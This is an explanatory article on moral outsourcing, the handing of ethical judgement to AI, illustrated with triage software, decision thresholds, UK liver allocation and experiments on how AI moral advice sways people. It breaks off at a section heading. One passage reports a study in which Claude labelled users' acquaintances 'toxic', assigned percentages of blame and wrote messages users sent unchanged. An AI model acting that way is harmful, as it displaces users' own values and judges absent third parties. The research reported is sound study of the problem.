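# Moral outsourcing: what happens to oversight and public trust when people leave ethical judgement to AI

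## What is moral outsourcing?

Moral outsourcing is the practice of handing an ethical judgement, or the responsibility for it, to an automated system. The phrase dates from 2018 and is used in the debate about artificial intelligence, though the worry behind it is older. For example, suppose two patients reach an emergency department within minutes of each other, and the triage nurse, who sorts patients by urgency, has one free bay. A man in his seventies has a mild fever and a fast pulse. A woman of thirty has a broken wrist and is in severe pain. Software ranks the man first, and the nurse takes him through without asking why the woman should wait.

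The ranking is an AI recommendation, meaning an output that proposes a decision to a person who is formally free to reject it. It relies on a prediction that the man is more likely to deteriorate over the next few hours, which later events will either support or contradict. Putting him first also requires a value judgement, meaning a judgement about what matters and how much. Here, the judgement is that the risk of deterioration matters more than pain or time already spent waiting. Most clinicians would probably accept this, and the nurse might too on reflection, but the case counts as moral outsourcing because the nurse never considered it.

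Moral outsourcing differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The nurse would show automation bias by taking the man first while the woman's lips were turning blue, but in the case as described the ranking may be sound. Moral deference is closer to moral outsourcing. People defer morally when they adopt a moral view because an adviser holds it, without seeing the reasons for it. A nurse who came to believe that the woman ought to wait simply because the screen ranked her second would be deferring, but a tired nurse with a full waiting room may comply without forming any view about who ought to wait.

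The nurse is also there to provide human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, question and stop or change what a system does. The nurse can reverse the order, so this oversight exists on paper. *Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes conditions for the clinical use of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Under these conditions, clinicians need enough time, authority and support in their workflow to question or reject an output, because oversight without them is only nominal.

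### Where the phrase comes from

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who has led AI ethics teams at Accenture and Twitter, coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" to describe how technologists shift responsibility for their products onto the products themselves. In a 2018 TED talk, Chowdhury pointed out that nobody would speak of "my racist toaster" or "my sexist laptop", yet people readily apply the same adjectives to AI. Chowdhury told the Guardian in May 2023 that this language credits software with sentience and choice, which lets the people who built it avoid responsibility. Bias then seems inherent in the technology, and the technology's advance seems inevitable. Chowdhury compared the result to the philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of the Holocaust, in which whole populations took jobs and positions that made the killing possible. *‘I do not think ethical surveillance can exist’*, from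 the Berkman Klein Center, includes this passage from the interview: "There are very few fundamentally good or bad actors in the world." People follow incentives, which often favour shifting responsibility.

The idea is older than the name. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist of technology, told a TED audience that "We cannot outsource our responsibilities to machines" (quoted in Wayne State University's *Most Influential Thought Leaders in Business*). The talk was out by October 2016, when a blog post, *Zeynep Tufekci* (2016), highlighted Tufekci's remark that AI gives nobody a "Get out of ethics free" card. Chowdhury's use of the phrase has changed little since 2018. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out in 2026, Chowdhury applied it to layoffs and refusals of medical cover, where executives blame AI for decisions that people made.

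In the Observer column *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, Malik (2023) described moral outsourcing as "blaming machines for human decisions" and built the argument around one arrest. On the day after Thanksgiving 2022, police in Georgia stopped Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man, on the way to his mother's home (Fortune, 2023). They held warrants for two thefts in Louisiana, a state Reid said he had never visited. The warrants rested solely on a mistaken facial recognition match, and nobody had gathered corroborating evidence, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 515*. None of the police documents mentioned the software, and the warrants cited only "a credible source". Reid spent six days in jail while his family paid for lawyers in both states.

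Malik argues that the machine did rather little of this. People created and trained the software, and other people chose to deploy it. An officer accepted the match without question and obtained a warrant by describing it as a credible source. The police still refused to doubt the identification after Reid protested. Describing the episode as "the problem of AI" leaves out what all these people did.

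The case doesn't quite fit the definition, because the police concealed their use of the software rather than blaming it. The blaming that Malik objects to happens later, when public commentators describe such an arrest as something an algorithm did. In his lawsuit, Reid instead accused a sheriff's detective of misusing the technology. The suit ended in 2025, when the sheriff of Jefferson Parish agreed to pay $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

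### Blaming the machine and letting it judge

*The risk of moral outsourcing* (Hassen, 2025) later gave the term a different meaning from Chowdhury's: the delegation of ethical decisions to AI. In this sense, people let a machine's output determine what ought to happen, rather than only talking as if the machine had decided. Hassen argues against the practice on three grounds. First, AI systems lack the consciousness and subjective experience that genuine moral agency requires. Second, formal logic cannot capture the context on which human ethics depends, and trying to make it do so builds historical biases into the system. Third, people who hand over their moral judgements will become worse at making them, and accountability will weaken. Hassen supports the prediction about lost skill with theory rather than data. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is wrong to take a moral view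 from a machine.

Chowdhury and Hassen both deny that AI can be a moral agent, and both conclude that responsibility stays with people. Chowdhury's phrase describes how people talk about a decision after someone has made it, while Hassen's describes how they make it. This difference can make them seem to disagree, because Chowdhury holds that AI decides nothing and that it is misleading to say it does, whereas Hassen warns against letting it decide.

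AI can be blamed even when people made the ethical judgement themselves. Malik gives the example of employment, where people worry that AI will "eliminate jobs" although governments and corporations take the decisions that matter. A board might decide on redundancies to cut costs, without a recommendation from any AI system, and then cite AI as the reason in its announcement.

People can also hand a moral judgement to an AI and still blame themselves for the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, which employed the two first-named researchers. Among other things, they looked for users who delegated moral and value judgements to the assistant. Severe cases of the patterns they studied appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal matters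 such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude called a third party "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote complete messages that users appeared to send word for word. Transcripts seldom show what happened next, so the study mostly measures potential for harm. A few users did return to express regret, though. Some wrote of the messages, "It wasn't me", and some wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". The latter blamed themselves for letting the assistant judge how to treat another person.

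Something similar can happen at work, as Walton describes in *The Decision No One Authored*. People have the power to override a system, their employers expect and encourage them to use that power, and they answer for the outcome afterwards. Yet they never judge the values behind the decision, which they inherit from the system. The triage nurse fits this description. If the woman with the broken wrist complains about her wait, the nurse may accept full responsibility for it and still be unable to explain why risk should have come before pain. If the nurse instead replies that the computer put her second, the case becomes moral outsourcing in Chowdhury's sense as well as Hassen's.

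Some related terms overlap with moral outsourcing. *The perfect technological storm* suggests that AI may lull people into "moral complacency", a state in which they abdicate responsibility for decisions the technology has prompted. "Agency laundering" means obscuring one's responsibility for a decision by attributing it to a technology, which is close to what Chowdhury had in mind.

### How much judgement, and on whose knowledge?

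*The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of reliance on AI: consulting a system, deferring to it and delegating to it. It argues that in many everyday uses, the output replaces the user's reasoning rather than informing it. It also notes that decades of research on automation have found that people reject machine advice, often after seeing it err, as well as over-rely on it. It advises researchers "not to assume delegation but to locate it".

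Mühlhoff (2026), in *What does "delegation" mean in LLM use*, offers a way to locate where users of large language models delegate judgement. He classifies particular ways of prompting, whereas existing schemes tend to classify applications by sector, task or abstract category of risk. His two criteria are how much judgement the user delegates to the model and how much epistemic control the user keeps, meaning control over the body of knowledge the model draws on when it processes the prompt. Two prompts typed into the same interface can look alike but differ a good deal on both criteria. Mühlhoff treats the prompt as a "delegation artifact", a written trace of how people and systems have divided the thinking and the valuing between them.

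Mühlhoff's case studies are automated grading in education and the termination of contracts in public administration. The table applies his two questions to simplified, invented versions of these and to two hospital tasks.

| Use | Judgement delegated | Epistemic control kept |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse pastes in their own notes and asks for a shorter version to hand to the next shift | Little | High: the nurse wrote the notes and can check the summary against them |
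| A nurse asks a chatbot, with no document attached, for the usual warning signs of sepsis | Little | Low: the answer comes from training data that the nurse cannot inspect |
| A teacher uploads thirty essays with a marking scheme and asks for grades | Much | Fairly high: the teacher chose the material and can reread it |
| An official asks which contracts a department should end, and leaves the model to find its own grounds | Much | Low: the official does not know what the model relied on |

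Delegation is easy to miss in grading. A teacher who has supplied every document may feel in control, but most of grading is judging, and the teacher has handed that to the AI. Mühlhoff finds that interfaces and institutional framing can hide delegation on this scale. A button marked "suggest a grade", for example, makes the delegation look like help with paperwork.

He considers delegation ethical only while the model remains a tool. Users must keep control over the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and remain able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation "threatens to become moral abdication". The official in the table doesn't meet these conditions, having no view of their own about the contracts and no reason to give a contractor except the model's choice. The teacher meets them by reading the essays and changing marks that seem wrong, but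 not if they enter the grades unread. The nurse's question about sepsis raises less of a moral issue, although an unchecked answer could still hurt someone.

The scheme needs some adjustment to apply to triage software. It starts from prompts, and a nurse looking at a ranked list has not written one. Whoever configured the software delegated the judgement, perhaps years earlier and for every nurse in the department. The amount of judgement in a task is also a poor guide to its moral weight. Deciding who gets the last bed may take only a single yes or no, while translating a poem takes a great deal of judgement and rarely wrongs anyone.

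### Tools, experts and rules

Most reliance on machines is not moral outsourcing. *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing* (2016), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher on the work of Evan Selinger, defines technological outsourcing as using devices for everyday tasks that people would otherwise have to do themselves. Few people mind handing over arithmetic or directions, since only the result matters. Danaher mentions splitting a restaurant bill. A calculator can do the division, but the diners still have to decide whether an equal split is fair when one had soup and another had lobster.

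For Danaher, roughly, people are responsible for an outcome if they caused it, knew its important factual and moral features, and willed it. A device that carries out what its user already intends preserves those connections, and may even strengthen them by making the user more capable. The connections are more likely to weaken as the device acts more independently of what its user wants. By this test, a nurse who has decided that risk comes before pain, and who consults software to estimate the risk, is using a tool. The nurse in the opening case did not meet the knowledge condition, having never noticed that the ranking had a moral feature. Losing a skill does not by itself show that someone has outsourced moral judgement. Sharma and colleagues point out that a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains GPS is no less empowered. They would worry only if people needed the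 lost skill to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on it.

Following a human expert is harder to separate from moral outsourcing. A nurse who phones a consultant and follows the advice may not see the reasons for it, and Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as bad in itself, since children defer to parents. Answerability distinguishes the two cases better than the ability to explain, because a chatbot will produce reasons on request, often good ones, and some excellent doctors explain themselves badly. The consultant takes responsibility for the judgement, and a patient or regulator can call the consultant to account for it. Software cannot take responsibility in that way, which is why *Accountability for large language models in health care* treats delegation as a matter of the whole arrangement of model, workflow, oversight and institutional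 controls. It recommends that vendors, institutions and clinical services settle before deployment who will answer for foreseeable failures.

Rules and committees raise a similar difficulty, because a nurse who follows a written protocol does not weigh risk against pain afresh for each patient, and can follow it as unthinkingly as instructions on a screen. Human institutions do not always encourage people to think for themselves. *Towards AI-Assisted Morality* counts confession, indulgences and spiritual guidance in the Catholic Church as earlier forms of moral outsourcing, which comforted believers and also dulled their consciences. But a committee did weigh risk against pain when it argued about the protocol's order of priority and wrote it down. A patient who thinks the order unfair can tell the people who adopted it, and the woman with the broken wrist could ask them why she had to wait.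 Software that merely applies such a protocol adds little that is morally new, since the nurse is still following the committee. The position changes if the order of priority emerged from patterns in past data and nobody chose it.

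## Where is the ethical choice inside an AI recommendation?

A triage screen may show the nurse only a name, a percentage and a place in the queue. Somebody had to decide what the percentage would measure, how high it must be before the system recommends action, and how to order patients when there isn't enough care for everyone. Each decision involves a value judgement, even if the screen looks like a report of facts and the people who made the decision thought of it as a technical setting.

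### What the system predicts

Software cannot directly predict who needs help most, because hospital databases don't record that. Developers have to choose something the databases do record, such as deaths, transfers to intensive care or spending over the following year. Their choice determines which kinds of suffering count. If triage software predicts transfer to intensive care within twelve hours, a woman with a broken wrist will score close to zero however much pain she is in, and that score may be perfectly accurate as a prediction of transfer.

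The best-known example comes from the United States, where health systems offer extra support to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

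The algorithm predicted health care costs. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm scored them as if they were healthier. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes this as label bias, which arises when developers train a system on a stand-in for the outcome they care about. An algorithm with this fault can predict spending very well, so checking its predictions against actual spending would not reveal the problem. An insurer needs such predictions to budget for next year, but using them to decide who should get help caused the harm.

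Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The paper also notes that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the 2019 figures don't describe every such tool. Measuring illness more directly also has limits, because medical records understate the illness of people whose conditions doctors have missed. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* raises this problem about payments in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. It recommends broad consultation before anyone decides what a fair level of spending on each group would be.

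### Where the threshold lies

The threshold is the score above which a system recommends action. For example, a hospital might use software that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and recommends "escalation" (a call to a senior doctor and a closely monitored bed) when the risk is above the threshold.

The hospital can make two mistakes. It can escalate a patient who would have been fine, at a cost F, which covers the doctor's time, the bed and a frightening night for the patient. Or it can leave a patient waiting who then deteriorates, at a cost M. If the risk of deterioration is p, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only when the patient would have been fine. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

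p > F / (F + M)

Suppose two hospitals use the same software, and a patient has a 12% risk of deterioration. One hospital considers a missed deterioration nineteen times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, while the other considers it four times as bad.

| Cost of a missed deterioration | Threshold | Expected cost of escalating | Expected cost of waiting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 19F | 5% | 0.88F | 2.28F | Escalate |
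| M = 4F | 20% | 0.88F | 0.48F | Wait |

The hospitals agree on every medical fact about this patient but treat the patient differently. More data might raise or lower the 12%, but the hospitals would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one deterioration.

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A threshold of 10% implies that a missed deterioration is nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone at the hospital believes that. A hospital that keeps the vendor's default threshold, or picks whichever one produces a manageable number of alerts, has adopted a ratio without discussing it.

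This reasoning assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that among patients given a risk of 12%, about 12 in 100 really do deteriorate. If only 4 in 100 do, the hospital with the 5% threshold is escalating patients who, by its own values, should wait. The formula also assumes that correct decisions involve no loss, but a justified escalation still uses a bed, and the patient may come to some harm anyway. If those losses total C, the threshold becomes F / (F + M − C). With M = 19F and C = 4F, it rises from 5% to 6.25%.

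Finally, the formula assumes there are enough beds for the hospital to consider each patient separately. If thirty patients exceed the threshold and only ten beds are free, someone has to rank the patients.

### Who comes first when care is scarce

Donor livers are scarce, and there are several defensible ways to rank the people waiting for one. Ranking by need gives priority to the patient who would die soonest without a transplant. Ranking by utility favours the patient who would live longest with one. Ranking by benefit favours the patient whose life a transplant would probably extend the most. A desperately ill patient may rank first by need and last by utility on the same medical evidence.

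Most countries have traditionally ranked transplant patients by urgency, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. The UK used to offer livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre then chose a recipient by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In March 2018, the UK moved to a national list for livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. An algorithm now ranks most of the adults on that list by a Transplant Benefit Score.

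Ranking by benefit was a deliberate choice. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates organs in the UK, records that a working group set up in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation comparing need, utility and benefit, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and maximised life years across the population. Ranking by benefit best met the criteria set for the group, which did not include how patients felt while they waited.

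The algorithm calculates the score from 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor, including the age of each. Other parts of the policy apply different principles. The policy ranks super-urgent patients by how long they have been registered, subject to rules on blood group. When a liver reaches the main adult list, the computer chooses at random, with a 10% probability of offering it to people with "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, in order of waiting time.

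In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations object that the score counts survival only over the first five years, which understates what younger patients gain. Suppose a man of 65 and a woman of 30 would each survive the full five years with a new liver. Without one, he would live for one year and she would live for three. The score credits him with four extra years and her with two, so he ranks higher, even though she might live for forty years after the operation and he might live for fifteen. The organisations quote a modelling study which found that some older patients had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with highly urgent disease, even when the older patients did not meet the minimum criteria for joining the list.

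The five-year limit arose because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. The score gives a sixth year of life no value, even though nobody may have decided that it should. Removing the limit would also require a value judgement, because counting every remaining year would usually put the young before the old. A 65-year-old man close to death could reasonably object to that.

The organisations also want quality of life to count. One patient, who received a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the waiting list, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing."

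The scheme's results are respectable. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares patients who joined the list before and after the change. Before it, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after transplant did not differ significantly. A before-and-after comparison that includes the pandemic can't isolate the effect of the score, but the patient organisations accept that fewer people have died waiting. They object to who waits and for how long, which the total number of deaths doesn't measure.

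An official review has largely agreed with them. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the draft report, PSC Support welcomed the recommendations that age should not enter the score unadjusted, that the score should be based on need and include quality of life, and that patients should be able to appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. However, the policy in force from October 2025 still used the benefit score, with age included, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, describes it as the current method.

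### Weighing inside a language model

A hospital can look up the threshold in its triage software, but there is no comparable setting to look up when a nurse asks a large language model which of two patients should go first. Developers train the model on a vast body of text and then adjust its answers, partly through human feedback. Any weight it gives to pain, age or risk comes from that process. Zhu and Lazar (2026) note in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the later stages of training strongly affect which moral considerations a model mentions.

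The way someone describes a case can also change how a model weighs it. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third turned strangers into family. The available actions and their physical consequences stayed the same. The researchers put every version to 22 models sixty times, varying the format of the question and the order of the answers so that the effects of presentation would average out. The variations made nearly all the models more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had been strict about rules in the original dilemmas shifted about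 as much as the rest.

Some of this is reasonable, since most people think it matters whether a hostage is their own child. When Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's answers also changed with the description. But family ties shifted their answers most, by about 12 points, whereas most models' answers shifted most when the benefits were stated explicitly. Models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not reliably shift in the same way when the description changed. A hospital that tested a chatbot on a few standard cases would therefore learn little about its advice on a case described differently. The experiment did not cover triage, and the models included older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, "pain 8 out of 10" and "sobbing with pain, her daughter beside her" could plausibly lead to different advice about the same broken wrist.

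Morally irrelevant details can also affect a model's judgement. Zhu and Lazar cite research in which incidental emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They still think critics underrate the models. Philosophers had written marking schemes for a set of dilemmas, listing the points a good moral analysis should cover, and models' essays had scored rather poorly against them. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own marking schemes. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' schemes captured 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' schemes, while the same models' essays had scored 68% to 72%.

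This is good evidence that models can recognise morally relevant considerations, but weaker evidence about how they will weigh them in a particular answer. A nurse who follows the advice is relying on that weighing.

### Human rules contain values too

One objection is that people also make these ethical choices without AI. Written protocols rank patients, and a nurse working without one still has to choose between them. *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* found that there is still no consensus on how to ration critical care. Both the health professionals and the laypeople in its survey were less willing to give low priority to people with a short life expectancy if those people were also poor, disabled or from a minority.

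Written rules can also treat people badly, even when anyone can read them. The UK placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and children waited five times longer, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families objected, and on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

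The reply is correct but incomplete, and software even has an advantage. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias they found because the algorithm had given every patient a score. Thousands of private bedside decisions would have left them much less to examine.

The heart rule and the liver policy differ in how easily the people affected can find the value judgement and argue with it. Anyone could state the heart rule in a sentence, and a parent could see at once what it meant for their child. The liver policy names all 22 characteristics in the score, but the list doesn't show that being older tends to move a patient up. The seven patient organisations complained that the weight of each variable was unclear. In a clinic, the judgement appears as part of a survival estimate, and people tend to question an estimate's accuracy before its fairness.

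An ethical choice built into a system's threshold also applies to every patient. If one nurse gives pain too little weight, the nurse on the next shift may give it more, but the threshold's weighting stays the same. That consistency is good if the weighting is sound. If it isn't, a clinician who overrides the system helps one patient but leaves the threshold unchanged for the next.

Central control can make correction quick. In May 2023, after committee discussions, NHS Blood and Transplant set the liver score's factor for being in hospital to zero for patients without liver cancer. The factor was a statistically significant predictor, so the data alone did not require its removal. Central control also spreads mistakes just as quickly. In September 2019 an untested change altered how many patients appeared on the lists for named offers, and it stayed in place for eight days.

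Correction also depends on the institution carrying it out. PSC Support complains that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. Some of its members have relied on livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, which the national score does not allocate. Transplant centres choose who receives these livers, so their clinicians have been able to help patients left waiting under the score. The charity wants the centres to keep that discretion until a new scheme has proved fair.

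## Do people let AI change their moral judgements?

In experiments, people who read AI advice on a moral question tend to move their answers towards it, even when they consider the AI less trustworthy than a human adviser. The shift is usually modest. It doesn't seem to depend much on the reasons the AI gives, which suggests that some of it is moral deference. In real conversations, a small share of users go further and ask an AI to make the moral judgement for them.

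### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked several times in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

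The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed them to people who were about to judge a version of the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch version, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

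Each participant read one answer, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". In both versions, participants approved of the sacrifice more often after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. ChatGPT's influence in the bridge version looked weaker than the moral advisor's, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

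The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed the answers of only 767. As they had announced in advance, they dropped anyone who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. This made the comparison between ChatGPT and the moral advisor cleaner, but it left only people who had paid attention, so the results may overstate the effect on someone who skims. Because everyone received advice of one kind or the other, the experiment can't show how far either argument moved people from what they would have thought on their own.

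Participants underestimated how much the advice influenced them. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. That may have been true of many of them, but the judgements they said they would have made alone still varied with the advice they had read, which should not have happened if they had discounted it correctly. Participants also thought others were more easily influenced than themselves, since only 67% said the same of the other participants.

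Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgement, since users adopted its position as their own even though that position was more or less random. Consistent advice would remove that objection, but advice can also change when developers replace a model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian between versions, meaning more accepting of harm to some people for a greater total benefit.

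### A laptop promised to an uncle

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary conflicts than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK considered six such dilemmas. Each came with four sentences of advice recommending either the self-interested option or the altruistic one. The AI model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (self-interested) to 50 (altruistic). People given self-interested advice answered about 13 points closer to the self-interested end than people given altruistic advice. Participants rated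 Shields as more reliable than the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but the researchers detected no difference in how much the two influenced them.

That does not show that the two were equally influential. The statistics are consistent with a gap of about ten points in either direction, which is nearly as large as the effect of the advice. This study, too, had no group that answered without advice. A much larger study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. Its participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice. So distrust of AI does not reliably protect people from its influence, whether or not humans and machines are equally persuasive.

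In their second study, Landes and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after the advice. The 490 participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, along with five other dilemmas. They then tested "AdviceAI", which was presented as an experimental chatbot but was actually GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give some participants useful advice and others advice that only looked useful. When one person asked how to handle idle teammates on a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After three exchanges, participants returned to their original dilemma and read sensible advice attributed to AdviceAI.

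The absurd adviser persuaded participants just as well as the useful one, even though they had noticed it was worse. Before returning to the dilemma, they gave it an average rating of −33 and the useful one 38, on a scale from −50 to 50.

Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point slider. However, this figure counts movement in any direction, including away from the advice, so it overstates persuasion. The model that the researchers fitted to their data gives the net movement in each group:

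| AdviceAI's earlier advice | Its advice on the dilemma | Average net movement |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Self-interested | 17.6 points towards self-interest |
| Absurd | Self-interested | 17.6 points towards self-interest |
| Useful | Altruistic | 6.2 points towards altruism |
| Absurd | Altruistic | 11.5 points towards altruism |

The absurd adviser's apparent advantage with altruistic advice was not statistically significant, but there was no evidence in these results that a bad track record made people more resistant.

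The shifts are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose these two dilemmas partly for how well AI advice had worked on them in the first study. The participants' forgiveness of the absurd adviser may also have been reasonable. They raised its average rating from −33 to about zero after reading the final piece of advice, which was sensible. Some may have thought that the chatbot had improved, or that a poor adviser had for once made a good point.

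### Do the AI's reasons matter?

If people were persuaded because the adviser made a good point, they were not deferring. Suppose the triage software from the opening example shows a short explanation beside its ranking. One nurse reads that a fever and a fast pulse can mean sepsis, and agrees that this risk matters more than the woman's pain. Another notices only that the explanation is tidy and has no obvious errors, and takes the man through. Both followed the recommendation, but only the first nurse weighed the reasons and made the judgement.

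Landes and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in their third study, with 663 new participants. AdviceAI was useful throughout the practice exchanges and then always recommended the self-interested option. Some participants read the same reasons as before. Others read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

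A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards self-interest, while one with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. The published averages imply that good reasons produced a shift of about 10 points, which was not significantly different from the shift with no reasons. The researchers infer that people check advice for obvious faults and follow it if it "seems good enough". On this account, people defer to AI, but they judge each answer separately rather than relying on the adviser's reputation.

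The researchers had not predicted the backfire effect and treat it with caution, but it shows that people were reading the advice. The evidence for deference is decent but not conclusive. The study could have missed a modest benefit from good reasons, since the gap of about three points was in their favour. People in the group without reasons could also supply their own, because the restated dilemma mentioned both $200 and $300, and the case for taking the larger sum is easy to work out. A better test would use a dilemma whose best argument is hard to think of. It would also include a group that answered twice without any advice, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look.

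In a separate experiment, *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people advice on a dilemma about sacrificing a life, with or without a justification. People were no more likely to accept the advice when it came with a justification. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human, so this kind of deference does not seem peculiar to AI and may be a habit people carry over from dealing with one another.

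Most participants in Landes and colleagues' third study reported that the AI had not affected their answer, and most rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change. Those who had read good reasons were more likely to report that the reasons had made them think again, but their answers had not moved significantly further. These results and the 80% in the trolley experiment are a reason to be careful with self-reports. A nurse who sincerely says that they would have put the man first anyway may be mistaken.

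### Asking an AI for the verdict

Unlike the participants in these experiments, the people Sharma and colleagues studied in their analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, discussed earlier, had asked for advice. Among other things, the analysis measured "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI, whose values might then displace theirs.

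The researchers graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a mild case, a user occasionally asks what Claude thinks about a question of values but still makes the final decision. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats Claude as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement to Claude, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

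According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, about 1 conversation in 70 was mild, 1 in 210 moderate and 1 in 2,100 severe during one week in December 2025. Nearly 7,900 of the 1.5 million conversations were moderate or severe. These rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for other things. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 8% were at least moderate on one of the study's three measures, which cover beliefs and actions as well as values.

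Almost all users in the moderate and severe cases asked outright for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and few argued with the answer. The verdict was most often about the character of someone in the user's life. In some severe cases, Claude divided the blame for a dispute into percentages.

Sharma and colleagues examined whether users liked these conversations by using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a judgement at odds with their own values. This is partly a result of the method, because one of the signs was an expression of regret.

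Favourable ratings matter because developers often use human preferences to train their models. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged answers that took over the user's judgement. Their test prompts were artificial, but the result gives little reason to expect ordinary training to remove the behaviour.

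All these rates are approximate. A Claude model did the grading, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, the two could still often disagree about whether a case was mild or moderate. More importantly, the study measures how often people asked Claude to judge, not how often Claude changed their minds. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted values in the main sample, but they could confirm one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so this is not very reassuring.

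### Why people might ask

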